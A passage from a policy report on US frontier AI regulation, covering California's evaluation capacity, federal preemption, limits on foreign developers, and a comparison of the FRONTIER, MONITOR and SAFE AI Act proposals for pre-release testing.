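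Regulators need people who can tell whether a test was adequate. Ziosi argues that California must strengthen its ability to conduct evaluations and get enough information about serious incidents. Companies compete with regulators for these experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

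In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53's own text allows federal law to override it.

Even a secure law with enough staff to enforce it has limited reach abroad. A California court can fine a company in San Francisco and perhaps a foreign one that sells in the state, but it has little hold on a Chinese developer with no business there. Domestic law can therefore ease a race between American companies, since each knows that its rivals face the same penalty. But it doesn't assure them that Chinese competitors will face one too, and they will cite those competitors when they ask for weaker rules.

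### Bills before Congress

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to test their models before release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive feature | Effect on the promise to test |
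|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model, but no federal standard would say which tests a company must run |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model is released | The company could not release the model until the government agreed |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Officials could see that the company had skipped the test, and a victim could sue over the results |

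The MONITOR Act would change the example most directly, because the company would need approval in advance and the government would not have to prove a breach afterwards. But approval at release comes too late for a model that the company already uses internally to speed up its research. The SAFE AI Act handles this better because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which is closest to the speed limits that Amodei proposed in November.

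None of the three looks close to passing. In September Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball, and Congress was at an impasse. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.
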